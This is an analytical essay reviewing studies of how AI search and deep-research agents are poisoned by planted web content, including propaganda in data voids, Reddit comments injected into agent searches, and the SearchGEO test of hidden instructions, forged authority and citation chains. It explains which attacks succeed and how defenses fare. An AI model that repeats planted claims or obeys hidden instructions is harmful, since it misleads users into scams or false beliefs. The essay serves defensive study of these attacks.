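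DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the articles are newer. The claim that LLM training data "has already been compromised" therefore rests on other sources, mainly RT and some press releases. Completing an article from its first sentence shows only that the text was in the training data. A chat assistant built on the same model might still reject the article's claim when asked about it.

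DFRLab adds that a company can block a website from its search tool at once, but can repair a model that has absorbed such text only by retraining it completely, which is expensive. The difference is real but probably overstated, because an accurate page in the prompt can correct some of the errors a model learned in training. The experiments on knowledge conflicts showed that models often answer from a supplied document rather than from what they learned.

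### A sanctioned foundation in the answers of five models

The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organization. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have imposed sanctions on it. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, in which Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine examined how language models handle the foundation's material.

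They took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, wrote prompts about them in English, German and French, and gave these to five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports a total of 3,000 answers, which works out at four for each combination of claim, language and model. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed a claim or repeated it uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. It rejected or debunked the claim in 52%.

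Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that all five models cited the foundation favorably at least once. When asked about an invented story that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products, GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. Few reliable outlets are likely to have covered such a lurid story, so this was probably another void.

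An answer can leave out the sanctions and still be accurate, so the two percentages can't be added to show that the foundation influenced almost half of the answers. GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 are small, cheap models, though Miller calls them "frontier" models. OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini and had offered it only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral said that the test used the raw model and not its finished product, which checks context. These are fair objections to any claim about what the public sees, though other companies build their own products on such models.

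Demos goes further and argues that the foundation's websites are designed for machines to read, partly because 98% of the audited pages let crawlers extract unlimited text. The flyingpenguin post objects that this setting is a default in a common WordPress plug-in, and that Demos's own page about the report has it too. If so, the setting is almost no evidence of intent. The spread of the material over many sites is better evidence. The answers cited 437 different links, and Miller describes a group of sites that make one source look like many. When a model compares its sources, this looks like independent confirmation.

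In the same post, the author criticizes Demos for never checking whether the foundation's claims came from retrieved pages or from training data. The links make retrieval likely for the answers that contain them, but Demos could have settled the question by testing the models with search switched off. The author also finds it suspicious that NewsGuard's Australian audit also produced 16.6%. This objection is weak because two unrelated audits can easily produce the same number.

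### From 5% to 70%

The highest rates come from an audit that deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, collecting 128 answers from each. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. These rates include claims that were contested but not necessarily false, and some of the answers also rebutted the claim. Even so, the result shows that Claude's success with the hot-dog article is weak evidence of how it answers questions on other neglected subjects.

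| Audit | Subject of the questions | Systems | Answers that repeated or favored the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, from widely debunked to obscure | 4 | 5% |
| Demos | 50 claims by one sanctioned foundation | 5 | 17% |
| NewsGuard | 15 stories spread by the Pravda network | 10 | 34% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 70–71% |

The four audits used different definitions and different models, so the table cannot show a trend over time. The choice of subject and wording may explain most of the differences. For the public as a whole, the rate would be

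overall rate = Σ_c (share of users' questions of kind c) × (rate for kind c)

If 1% of people's questions about Ukraine fall into a void where 70% of answers repeat a false claim, and the rate elsewhere is close to zero, about 0.7% of all answers about Ukraine repeat such a claim. If 10% of the questions fall into a void, about 7% of answers do. None of the audits measured this share, because the researchers wrote or selected the questions themselves. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on what people ask, which would show the share.

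The lack of such data also weakens the estimate in American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The calculation starts from survey data on chatbot use for news and Google's figures on the popularity of Ukraine as a subject. The final step requires the share of ordinary answers that show Russian influence, which an audit built on selected falsehoods cannot provide.

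Other states besides Russia have an interest in such answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. The advertising firm that built the site received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The column includes no measurement of the effect on chatbots, so the case is stronger evidence that effort and money were spent than that they changed chatbots' answers.

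### When the false claim costs the reader money

Commercial falsehoods can do harm sooner than political ones, because people often ask an assistant just before they buy something. Germain found assistants repeating reviews of a medical product that came from a fake study on the web, and financial advice that came from sponsored articles. He also recalled a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own ranking of itself as number one in about 44% of cases. That figure is secondhand, and some of those rankings may be accurate.

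A false telephone number is even easier to pass off as real. Few pages give the number of a small company's support line, so few would contradict a false one, and a user cannot tell from the digits whether it is genuine. If a fraudster planted a number in this way, a customer who called it could give card details or a password to a stranger.

Training data can also contain contact details. In DFRLab's test, Llama 3.1 405B reliably completed the phone number and web address from a press release when given the company's name. That number was apparently genuine, but the model would have learned a false one in the same way, and blocking the website afterward would not have removed it from the model. The safest source for a company's number is a bill, a bank card or the company's own website.

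## One forum comment that reaches many research reports

Germain had to publish his own page and wait for assistants to find it. It can be easier to add a sentence to a page they already read, such as a busy Reddit thread, where anyone with an account can comment. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with citations.

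When the researchers asked related questions in different wordings, the agents' searches kept returning the same few pages, and members of the public can write on many of them. One comment on such a page can therefore reach the reports of many people who asked different questions, even though an outsider cannot know exactly what each agent will search for.

### The same pages for related questions

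The researchers wrote 230 questions on subjects where a false answer could do harm, and had GPT-5.1 rephrase them into more than 4,000. To save money, they tested a random sample of 11 topics with 176 questions. The topics included restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrencies, food supplements, and how to cancel a contract with the internet provider Xfinity or reach its customer service.

They put the questions to three freely available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google's search results and the language model GPT-4o mini. Between 17 and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, meaning pages that the public can write or edit. Reddit accounted for 54 to 71% of these, and YouTube and Facebook for most of the rest. The remaining 6 to 9% came from Wikipedia and four other sites.

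These shares are probably higher than for ordinary searches, because the researchers favored subjects on which search engines tend to return forum posts. However, they counted only eight large platforms and left out others, such as Xfinity's own customer forum, which several of their sample reports cite.

The recurrence of a page is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

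recurrence = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions on the topic

Zhang and colleagues report that a single page was retrieved for at most 48% of a topic's questions, which is consistent with a page that STORM retrieved for 16 of the 33 questions about Xfinity. The true maximum may be higher, since OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions, the total number on that topic. How often pages recurred depended heavily on the subject. STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages for at least two Xfinity questions each, but only one such page for weight-loss supplements, where health authorities and similar sites probably dominate the results.

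The agents also shared many of these pages. Of the 54 that recurred in Co-STORM, 37 also recurred in STORM, so a comment placed to target one agent would often reach another. The researchers measure overlap by dividing the number of shared pages by the number that recurred in either agent. The result is only 0.20, mainly because STORM had three times as many recurring pages as Co-STORM.

### Exposure, citation and mention

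The study distinguishes exposure, citation and mention. Exposure means the agent retrieves and uses a page containing planted text. Citation means the final report lists that page as a source. Mention means the report names the product the attacker wants to promote. A citation alone is weak evidence that the planted text influenced the report, because the report may cite a thread for something another user wrote.

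All the promoted products were fictional, and no report named one without exposure. The chance of a mention is therefore

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure)

In an invented example, 200 people ask an agent where to buy used books in the library's city, and the rival bookshop has praised itself in a forum thread. If the agent retrieves the thread for 120 of the questions, exposure is 60%. If 54 of the resulting 120 reports name the shop, the mention rate given exposure is 45%, and the overall rate is 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%. If the same comment were in a thread that the agent retrieved for only 20 of the 200 questions, and the mention rate given exposure were still 45%, about nine reports would name the shop, an overall rate of 4.5%.

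### Planting text without publishing it

Fake recommendations on the live web could have misled real people, so the researchers wrote GeoStorm, software that sits between the agent and the search engine. The agent runs a real search, and if a chosen page is among the results, GeoStorm adds the planted text to the end of that page's content before passing it to the agent. Otherwise, GeoStorm changes nothing.

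In the main test, the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks these systems from opening its threads. The planted text added about 13 words. In a second test, the agents received complete archived threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end.

This test shows how an agent responds to planted text it receives, but not whether a real comment would reach the agent. A moderator might delete the comment, or the search engine might leave it out of the snippet because it is new and far down a long thread. The test with full threads is therefore closer to what a real comment could achieve. In that test, the researchers put the text where an agent is least likely to read it, so a comment near the top might be more effective.

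### Snippets, several pages and full threads

The table gives the results as percentages.

| Planted text | Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page | Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| | STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| | OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| Snippet, three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1 | 66.1 | 40.9 | 61.9 |
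| | STORM | 87.5 | 64.6 | 45.8 | 52.4 |
| | OmniThink | 78.7 | 52.5 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| Full thread, three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| | STORM | 75.6 | 41.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| | OmniThink | 61.7 | 46.7 | 18.3 | 29.7 |

Zhang and colleagues' range of 38–51% for one page is the rate of mention given exposure, as they state in the introduction. In the abstract, they wrongly call it a citation rate. The overall rates for one page were 34–61% for citation and 22–37% for mention. In Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, Triedman himself put the success rate at 20 to 40%, which summarizes the results better than the abstract's range.

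Even the overall rates are somewhat inflated, because they cover only the runs to which the researchers had assigned a target page. Co-STORM's 30.7% is consistent with 39 mentions in 127 runs, but 39 mentions would be 22% of all 176 questions.

The researchers also seem to have chosen the target page separately for each question, so the table does not directly show what one comment on one page would do. The Xfinity questions allow a rough estimate. STORM's most frequently retrieved page had a recurrence of 48%, and STORM named the fake cancellation service in 43.5% of its reports on this topic after exposure. Multiplying the two suggests that a single sentence on that page would get the service named in about 21% of the reports, or seven of the 33.

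Adding more pages helped less than one might expect. If each of three pages independently had a 60.6% chance of reaching Co-STORM, at least one would do so in

1 − (1 − 0.606)³ = 94%

of runs. The measured figure was 66%, because the second and third pages recur less often than the first and tend to come up for the same questions. The researchers also planted text throughout a whole subreddit, one of Reddit's topical forums. This raised STORM's mention rate to 51% but lowered OmniThink's to 20%.

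When the agents retrieved full threads, the planted text made up only 0.5 to 4% of what they retrieved. For all three agents, the mention rate after encountering a target page was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with three full threads than with snippets from three pages. Co-STORM's overall mention rate fell by more than half, mostly because it encountered the target pages less often. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on mentions as small, but they compare three full threads with a snippet from one page.

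### Why the agents differ

Co-STORM puts every retrieved snippet into the notes from which it writes its report, so it cited the planted page in every run with exposure. STORM generates questions for its sources from three perspectives, in three rounds each, then truncates the collected material at 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces and selects the three most similar to each section of its report. Planted text has to rank above genuine text in similarity to be selected, and OmniThink had the lowest mention rates in the table.

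How often the agents named a fake product or company also depended on the subject. After being exposed to a one-page snippet, the three agents named a fake roadside assistance company in 45 to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers suggest that an unknown cryptocurrency looks more out of place next to Bitcoin than an unknown towing service does in a list of local firms.

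They also varied the length of the planted text on the Xfinity questions. When the text was about eight words long, the agents often cited the page but named the fake service in only 15 to 43% of exposed reports. At about 20 words, Co-STORM named it in 100% of exposed reports and STORM in 89%, and longer texts added little. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25 and 50% at every length.

These figures come from small samples. Co-STORM named the fake service in 72% of exposed reports in this test but 41% in the main test, although both used the same topic and a text of about 13 words. Even Co-STORM's average over all topics comes from only 77 exposed reports and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

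### A fake compound in answers about supplements

Zhang and colleagues then collected Reddit posts about whether to take a supplement or an experimental drug, and rewrote them as 460 questions. Many of the posts concerned peptides and other substances with little formal evidence. The planted text recommended a fictional compound instead of the one in the question.

The agent met the planted text for 99 questions, cited the page for 97 and named the fake compound for 46. The overall mention rate was therefore

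99/460 × 46/99 = 46/460 = 10%

When the searches returned a target page, the rate was 46%, close to Co-STORM's average for fake products. The overall rate was 10% because the searches returned such a page for only about a fifth of the questions. Even a 10% rate could cause harm, since someone may inject what the report recommends.

In one sample report, the agent combined the planted comment with real user reviews from a drug information website and wrote that "some" dissatisfied users had switched to the fake compound. A report on Xfinity likewise described "some customers" turning to the fake cancellation service. Both reports presented one invented experience as a pattern among users, and readers could discover that it came from a single comment only by opening the cited thread.

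### Three defenses

The simplest defense is to block websites where the public can post. The researchers removed the eight platforms from Co-STORM's search results and ran all 176 questions again without planted text. The number of web addresses per report fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the reports were 33 words shorter. A language model rated the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

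Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defense they studied stops the attack without making reports worse. A loss of 0.04 points only weakly supports this. They argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and would not show the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about restaurants, but blocking seems reasonable for subjects such as medicines or customer-service numbers, where an anonymous comment is a poor source anyway. Blocking does not stop attacks through sites missing from the list, including company forums.

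Screening the retrieved text is more selective. The researchers estimated that having a language model check each user-generated source would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and that checking every source would add 33 to 61%. They call this prohibitively expensive, which seems too strong for checking only user-generated sources. However, they did not test how well screening would work.

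They did test a cheaper filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text of T tokens is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens))

Some older poisoning methods produce garbled passages, which a filter can catch by removing text with high perplexity. Here, a language model wrote the planted text, which was generally more fluent than real users' comments. In a comparison of 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without, the snippet with planted text had the lower perplexity in 67.5% of random pairs. A normal filter would therefore tend to discard genuine comments first. Removing low-perplexity text instead would not help much, since many genuine users also write fluently. The researchers did not measure how either filter would affect the quality of reports.

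The third defense looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Reports with a planted product had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to clean reports on the same question, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues infer that manipulated reports do not stand out, but the clean pairs mostly answered different questions, so they would be less alike anyway. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. Cosine similarity is also poor at detecting one added sentence. The researchers again did not measure any effect on report quality. They also did not check whether any other source mentions the product, which would have exposed every fake in the study.

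### What the commercial agents cite

Zhang and colleagues attacked only the three open agents because they could not insert text into the searches that commercial agents run on their companies' servers. Instead, they gave two commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, the same 176 questions and counted the sources in the reports.

User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157). About 58% of those 623 citations went to Reddit, which is 7% of all Gemini's citations. Nearly a third went to YouTube, and one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity appeared in 19 reports. A stranger can comment under a YouTube video but cannot change the video, and Gemini may not read the comments. OpenAI's agent cited user-generated content only three times in 748 citations, although it may have read other such pages without citing them.

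The researchers suggest that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open agents. Its citations show that it retrieves pages users can edit, but how often it would then mention content planted there is unknown. That rate depends on the model and on how the agent selects sources, and Gemini is far more capable than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. The same caution applies to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which presents the results as evidence about the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

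Some evidence suggests that comments reach commercial assistants. Shanzila Ahmed, who runs a marketing startup, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). But she sells this service, and a citation does not show that the post changed the answer.

### How the forums responded

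Volunteer moderators on Reddit had noticed the problem before the study became widely known. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They blamed companies that post there to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The Cornell researchers contacted 404 Media only after that article, so their study did not prompt the ban.

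Members can still discuss these subjects in weekly shared threads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). One moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. The rule also leaves older threads in place, so search agents can still find them.

Other forums took similar steps. According to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*, moderators of a forum about business software banned promotional posts in June. Moderators of r/jewelry warned members about disguised marketing after a jewelry company advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager". One agency's prices start at $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or roughly $25 to $70 per mention at the starting price.

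Reddit said in July that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. The company attributed the catch to better tools rather than a large increase in spam. The Star adds that volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025. None of these figures shows how many planted comments remain. Google has extended its spam rules to attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell study as a reason to expect that the rules will be hard to enforce.

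A short comment gives a moderator little information to judge it by. As Zhang told 404 Media, a planted restaurant tip can look just like one from a satisfied customer, and a forum can hardly forbid people to recommend restaurants. Some of Ahmed's clients avoid outside moderators by starting their own subreddits, where they decide which posts stay up.

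## Thirteen models shown fabricated evidence

The three research agents in the Reddit study all ran on the same small model, so the results cannot show how much the choice of model matters. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead ran one simple search agent on 13 models from eight families and replaced some of its real search results with fabricated ones. They named the test SearchGEO, after generative engine optimization, the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it.

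The test has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service and a claim about it, for example that a supplement named GlucoBalance Pro controls blood sugar. The agent's search tool returned up to ten saved Google results. In the manipulated runs, fabricated results took the first place or the first three places. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the answer recommended the invented product. Advice to try it after seeing a doctor still counted as a recommendation.

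Every model answered each question once with the real results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 264 manipulated cases per model. After the researchers corrected one mistaken judgment, no model had recommended an invented product in any of the 572 runs with the real results, so the whole success rate is due to the planted text.

The software forced the agent's first search to return the planted results, whereas the agents in the Reddit study often missed the target page. SearchGEO measures what a model does with a fabricated page at the top of its results, but a real seller would first have to get the page there.

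### The kinds of manipulation

Hidden text is in a page's code, where human visitors do not see it but the agent's software may read it. The researchers tried two versions, an instruction to favor the product and a false statement that a study had found it effective. A misleading snippet is a short summary under a search result that promotes the product, although the page itself never mentions it.

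Forged authority uses a single page falsely attributed to an institution or an expert, with invented credentials. False agreement uses three pages of different types, such as a news article and a forum thread, that praise the product without referring to one another. In a citation chain, a review cites a fake authoritative page, and a forum post cites both.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which selected models recommended the invented product. Each model's rate for a single kind of manipulation is rounded to a whole number and based on 44 questions, so one case changes it by 2.3 percentage points.

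| Model | Hidden instruction | Hidden false statement | Misleading snippet | Forged authority | False agreement | Citation chain | All kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 18 | 2 | 27 | 73 | 66 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 45 | 75 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 52 | 50 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 | 34 | 61 | 20.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 17.4 |
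| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 27 | 30 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 32 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 23 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 13.4 |

The hidden instructions succeeded in only two of 572 cases. On Gemini 3 Flash, a false statement hidden in the same places succeeded eight times and an instruction once, so the model resisted text that looked like an order more often than text that looked like evidence. More elaborate hidden instructions might succeed more often.

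Three of the six kinds of manipulation hardly worked on any model, which lowers every model's overall rate. Without them, the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product rises from 31% to 55%. The success of the citation chain also varied by subject, averaging 66% across all models on consumer technology, 42% on law, 23% on health and 18% on finance. Developers may train models to be more careful about health and money, but the study did not test this.

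### Differences between the models

Within each family, the larger or more expensive model did better than the cheaper ones. Chen and colleagues warn that people who pay less may get a less safe assistant without knowing it. The differences between families were larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than three times as often as the very small GPT-5.4 nano. Even within a family, a stronger model can fail where a weaker one succeeds. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 18 of the 56 cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented product.

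The models that best resisted the fabricated evidence seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and the researchers infer that it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. But GPT-5.4 nano and MiniMax M2.7 searched even less and did worse, so searching little doesn't protect a model by itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, 4.9 times per question, and about a third of its searches went beyond the saved results to live Google, where the researchers had planted nothing. On the real web, some of those searches might have found more planted pages.

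None of the 264 attempts to manipulate Claude succeeded, but if the cases were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.1% by the same 95% standard as for the hot-dog test. The real limit is higher because the same 44 questions recur under every kind of manipulation. For the citation chain alone, with 44 cases, the limit is 6.6%.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the fabricated pages, judged all the answers and was itself one of the models tested. In one check, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every judgment in a sample. In another, Opus rewrote some of the fabricated pages, and at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's 308 results changed. Both checks used only GPT-5.4 mini's answers, so they don't show how the Gemini models would have responded to pages that GPT-5.4 mini hadn't written.

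The ranking is also a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. All 13 models were available by May, the two from OpenAI were small, and none was a Claude Opus model.

### What models found convincing in 2024

Earlier studies had found that models do not weigh evidence as people do. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two real web paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which one its answer followed. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer followed it.

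The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added one line stating that the text was about the question. Paragraphs more similar to the question also had higher win rates in four of the five models, though not in GPT-4. In such a system, the retriever and then the model favor a paragraph that matches the question well.

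However, Wan and colleagues had removed the web addresses, dates and headings, and had instructed the models to use only the supplied text. The models could not consider who had published a paragraph, which people often use to decide whether to believe it.

Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, did vary the stated source. They gave Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon multiple-choice questions with an answer recommended by another model. The models often followed the recommendation, even when the explanation for it was wrong, but less often on questions they found easy. Describing the adviser as an expert or as confident strengthened the effect only a little. Telling the models to be very critical of the advice mostly failed to reduce the effect, as did showing them five solved examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the advice.

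These models are long out of date, but SearchGEO's results are consistent with a small effect of authority. Forged authority succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. SearchGEO did not test the same claims on ordinary pages, so some of this rate may come from the claims themselves.

Being able to recognize a false claim may not protect a model either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested 12 models on problems in logic, arithmetic and science. Each model was asked to check a proposed answer and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem with that answer in the prompt. On the logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. They were also more easily persuaded by wrong answers that they already considered likely. Product recommendations differ from logic problems, but an agent that can spot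 a suspicious page could plausibly still be misled by it if nobody asks the agent to check.

### Distinct sources and repeated ones

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted results. With false agreement, one page succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating the same forged institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. The position of the planted results in the list, whether top, middle or bottom, also made little difference.

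The researchers conclude that distinct sources persuade the model and repetition does not. A likely reason is that a second copy gives the model nothing new, while a forum thread and a news article look like separate confirmation. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation. If each page had its own 39% chance of persuading the model, regardless of the others, the expected rates would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)² = 63% for two pages, and 1 − (1 − 0.39)³ = 77% for three

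The measured 55% and 77% are close to this. A seller with three different pages may simply get three attempts. The comparison is also uneven, because the repeated page came from the forged-authority condition and the distinct pages from the false-agreement condition.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested the effects of wording and source separately. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as news reports, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims that the models accepted. In the last column, the prompt included a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story.

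| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21 | 62 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when one outlet repeated them three times, but 71% when the identical text appeared under three outlets' names. With ten copies instead of three, its rate fell from 71% to 44%. Phi-4 responded to repetition as well as to the number of outlets, so it is not generally true that repetition has no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded mainly to different wording, which is close to the pattern that SearchGEO found in Gemini 3 Flash.

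The models could not know the truth about invented people, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates as false ones. The table therefore measures how readily the models believe reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only one report to accept a claim.

### Five reports with one origin

Probability theory gives the amount by which several reports should raise a reader's belief. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. If reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), the probability of that report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

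odds after the reports = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

Suppose a library visitor thinks there is a 20% chance that the branch closes on Easter Monday, or odds of 1 to 4. A local news site is four times as likely to report a closure if the branch closes than if it stays open. One report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If five sites each asked the library and all reported a closure, the odds would be ¼ × 4⁵ = 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

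If only the first site asked the library and the other four copied its article, those four would have printed the same thing whether or not the first site was right. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 50%. If the rival bookshop wrote all five articles, the probability stays at 20%, because the shop would have published even the first one either way.

Many real reports fall between these extremes, for instance when two journalists speak to the same official but check some details themselves. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the number of independent reports that k related ones are worth:

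effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. Five reports count as five independent reports if ρ = 0, as 1.7 if ρ = 0.5 and as one if ρ = 1. The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed and equally large on average. For yes-or-no reports, the exact values are somewhat lower when ρ is between 0 and 1.

Some of the newest models can do this calculation. Shao and colleagues gave models three reports from each of two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, treated three completely dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones instead of one. Telling the models to count each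 source only once helped Haiku when the reports were completely dependent, but made the two stronger models less accurate whenever the reports contained some independent information.

Web pages rarely show how they depend on one another, and copying is common in honest journalism. Metales and colleagues found that at least 19% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of another outlet's article. Their text-comparison software missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded, so a seller could easily hide that several pages share an origin.

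In SearchGEO's citation chain, the review and the forum post both named the page they relied on, so their common source was visible. By the calculation above, the three pages should count for little more than one. Yet the chain succeeded more often than false agreement on nine of the 13 models and less often on two. The models evidently treated the citations as confirmation and did not discount them for sharing a source.

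### Answers that moved only partway

A strict count of recommendations misses answers that mention the product favorably without recommending it. GPT-5.4 mini therefore also scored each answer from 0, for full agreement with a reference answer, to 1, for full acceptance of the planted claim. The shift is the difference from the same model's score without manipulation:

shift = score with planted results − score with real results

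Among cases that counted as failures for the attacker, the citation chain produced a shift of at least 0.3 in 54 of 359 (15%). The shares were 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for false agreement.

Some of these shifts are probably chance variation between runs. The hidden instructions almost never led to a recommendation, but large shifts still occurred in 2.5% of their failed cases, and in 2.7% of the failed cases with misleading snippets. Subtracting this background leaves about 12% for the citation chain, which is still a substantial hidden effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was 3%, hardly above the background.

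The models were also poor at judging their own manipulated answers. On consumer technology, Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate the credibility of its answer from 0 to 1. When a model had recommended the invented product, it rated its answer 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4 mini, which wasn't told about the manipulation, rated the same answers 0.30. The two ratings were close for the other answers, at 0.80 and 0.75, so a general tendency to rate their own answers higher explains little of the gap.

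### A prompt that demands independent sources

The researchers tried a defensive prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt ranked types of evidence by reliability, told the model to treat all web content as potentially hostile, and required two or three independent sources for any claim. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax M2.7.

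On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt stopped the hidden false statements and reduced the success rate of false agreement from 73 to 55%. It had almost no effect on forged authority. The citation chain's success rate went from 66 to 68%, probably because a chain of three pages appears to satisfy a requirement for two or three sources. The other two models did better against the chain, but it still succeeded in 45% of cases on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 25% on MiniMax M2.7.

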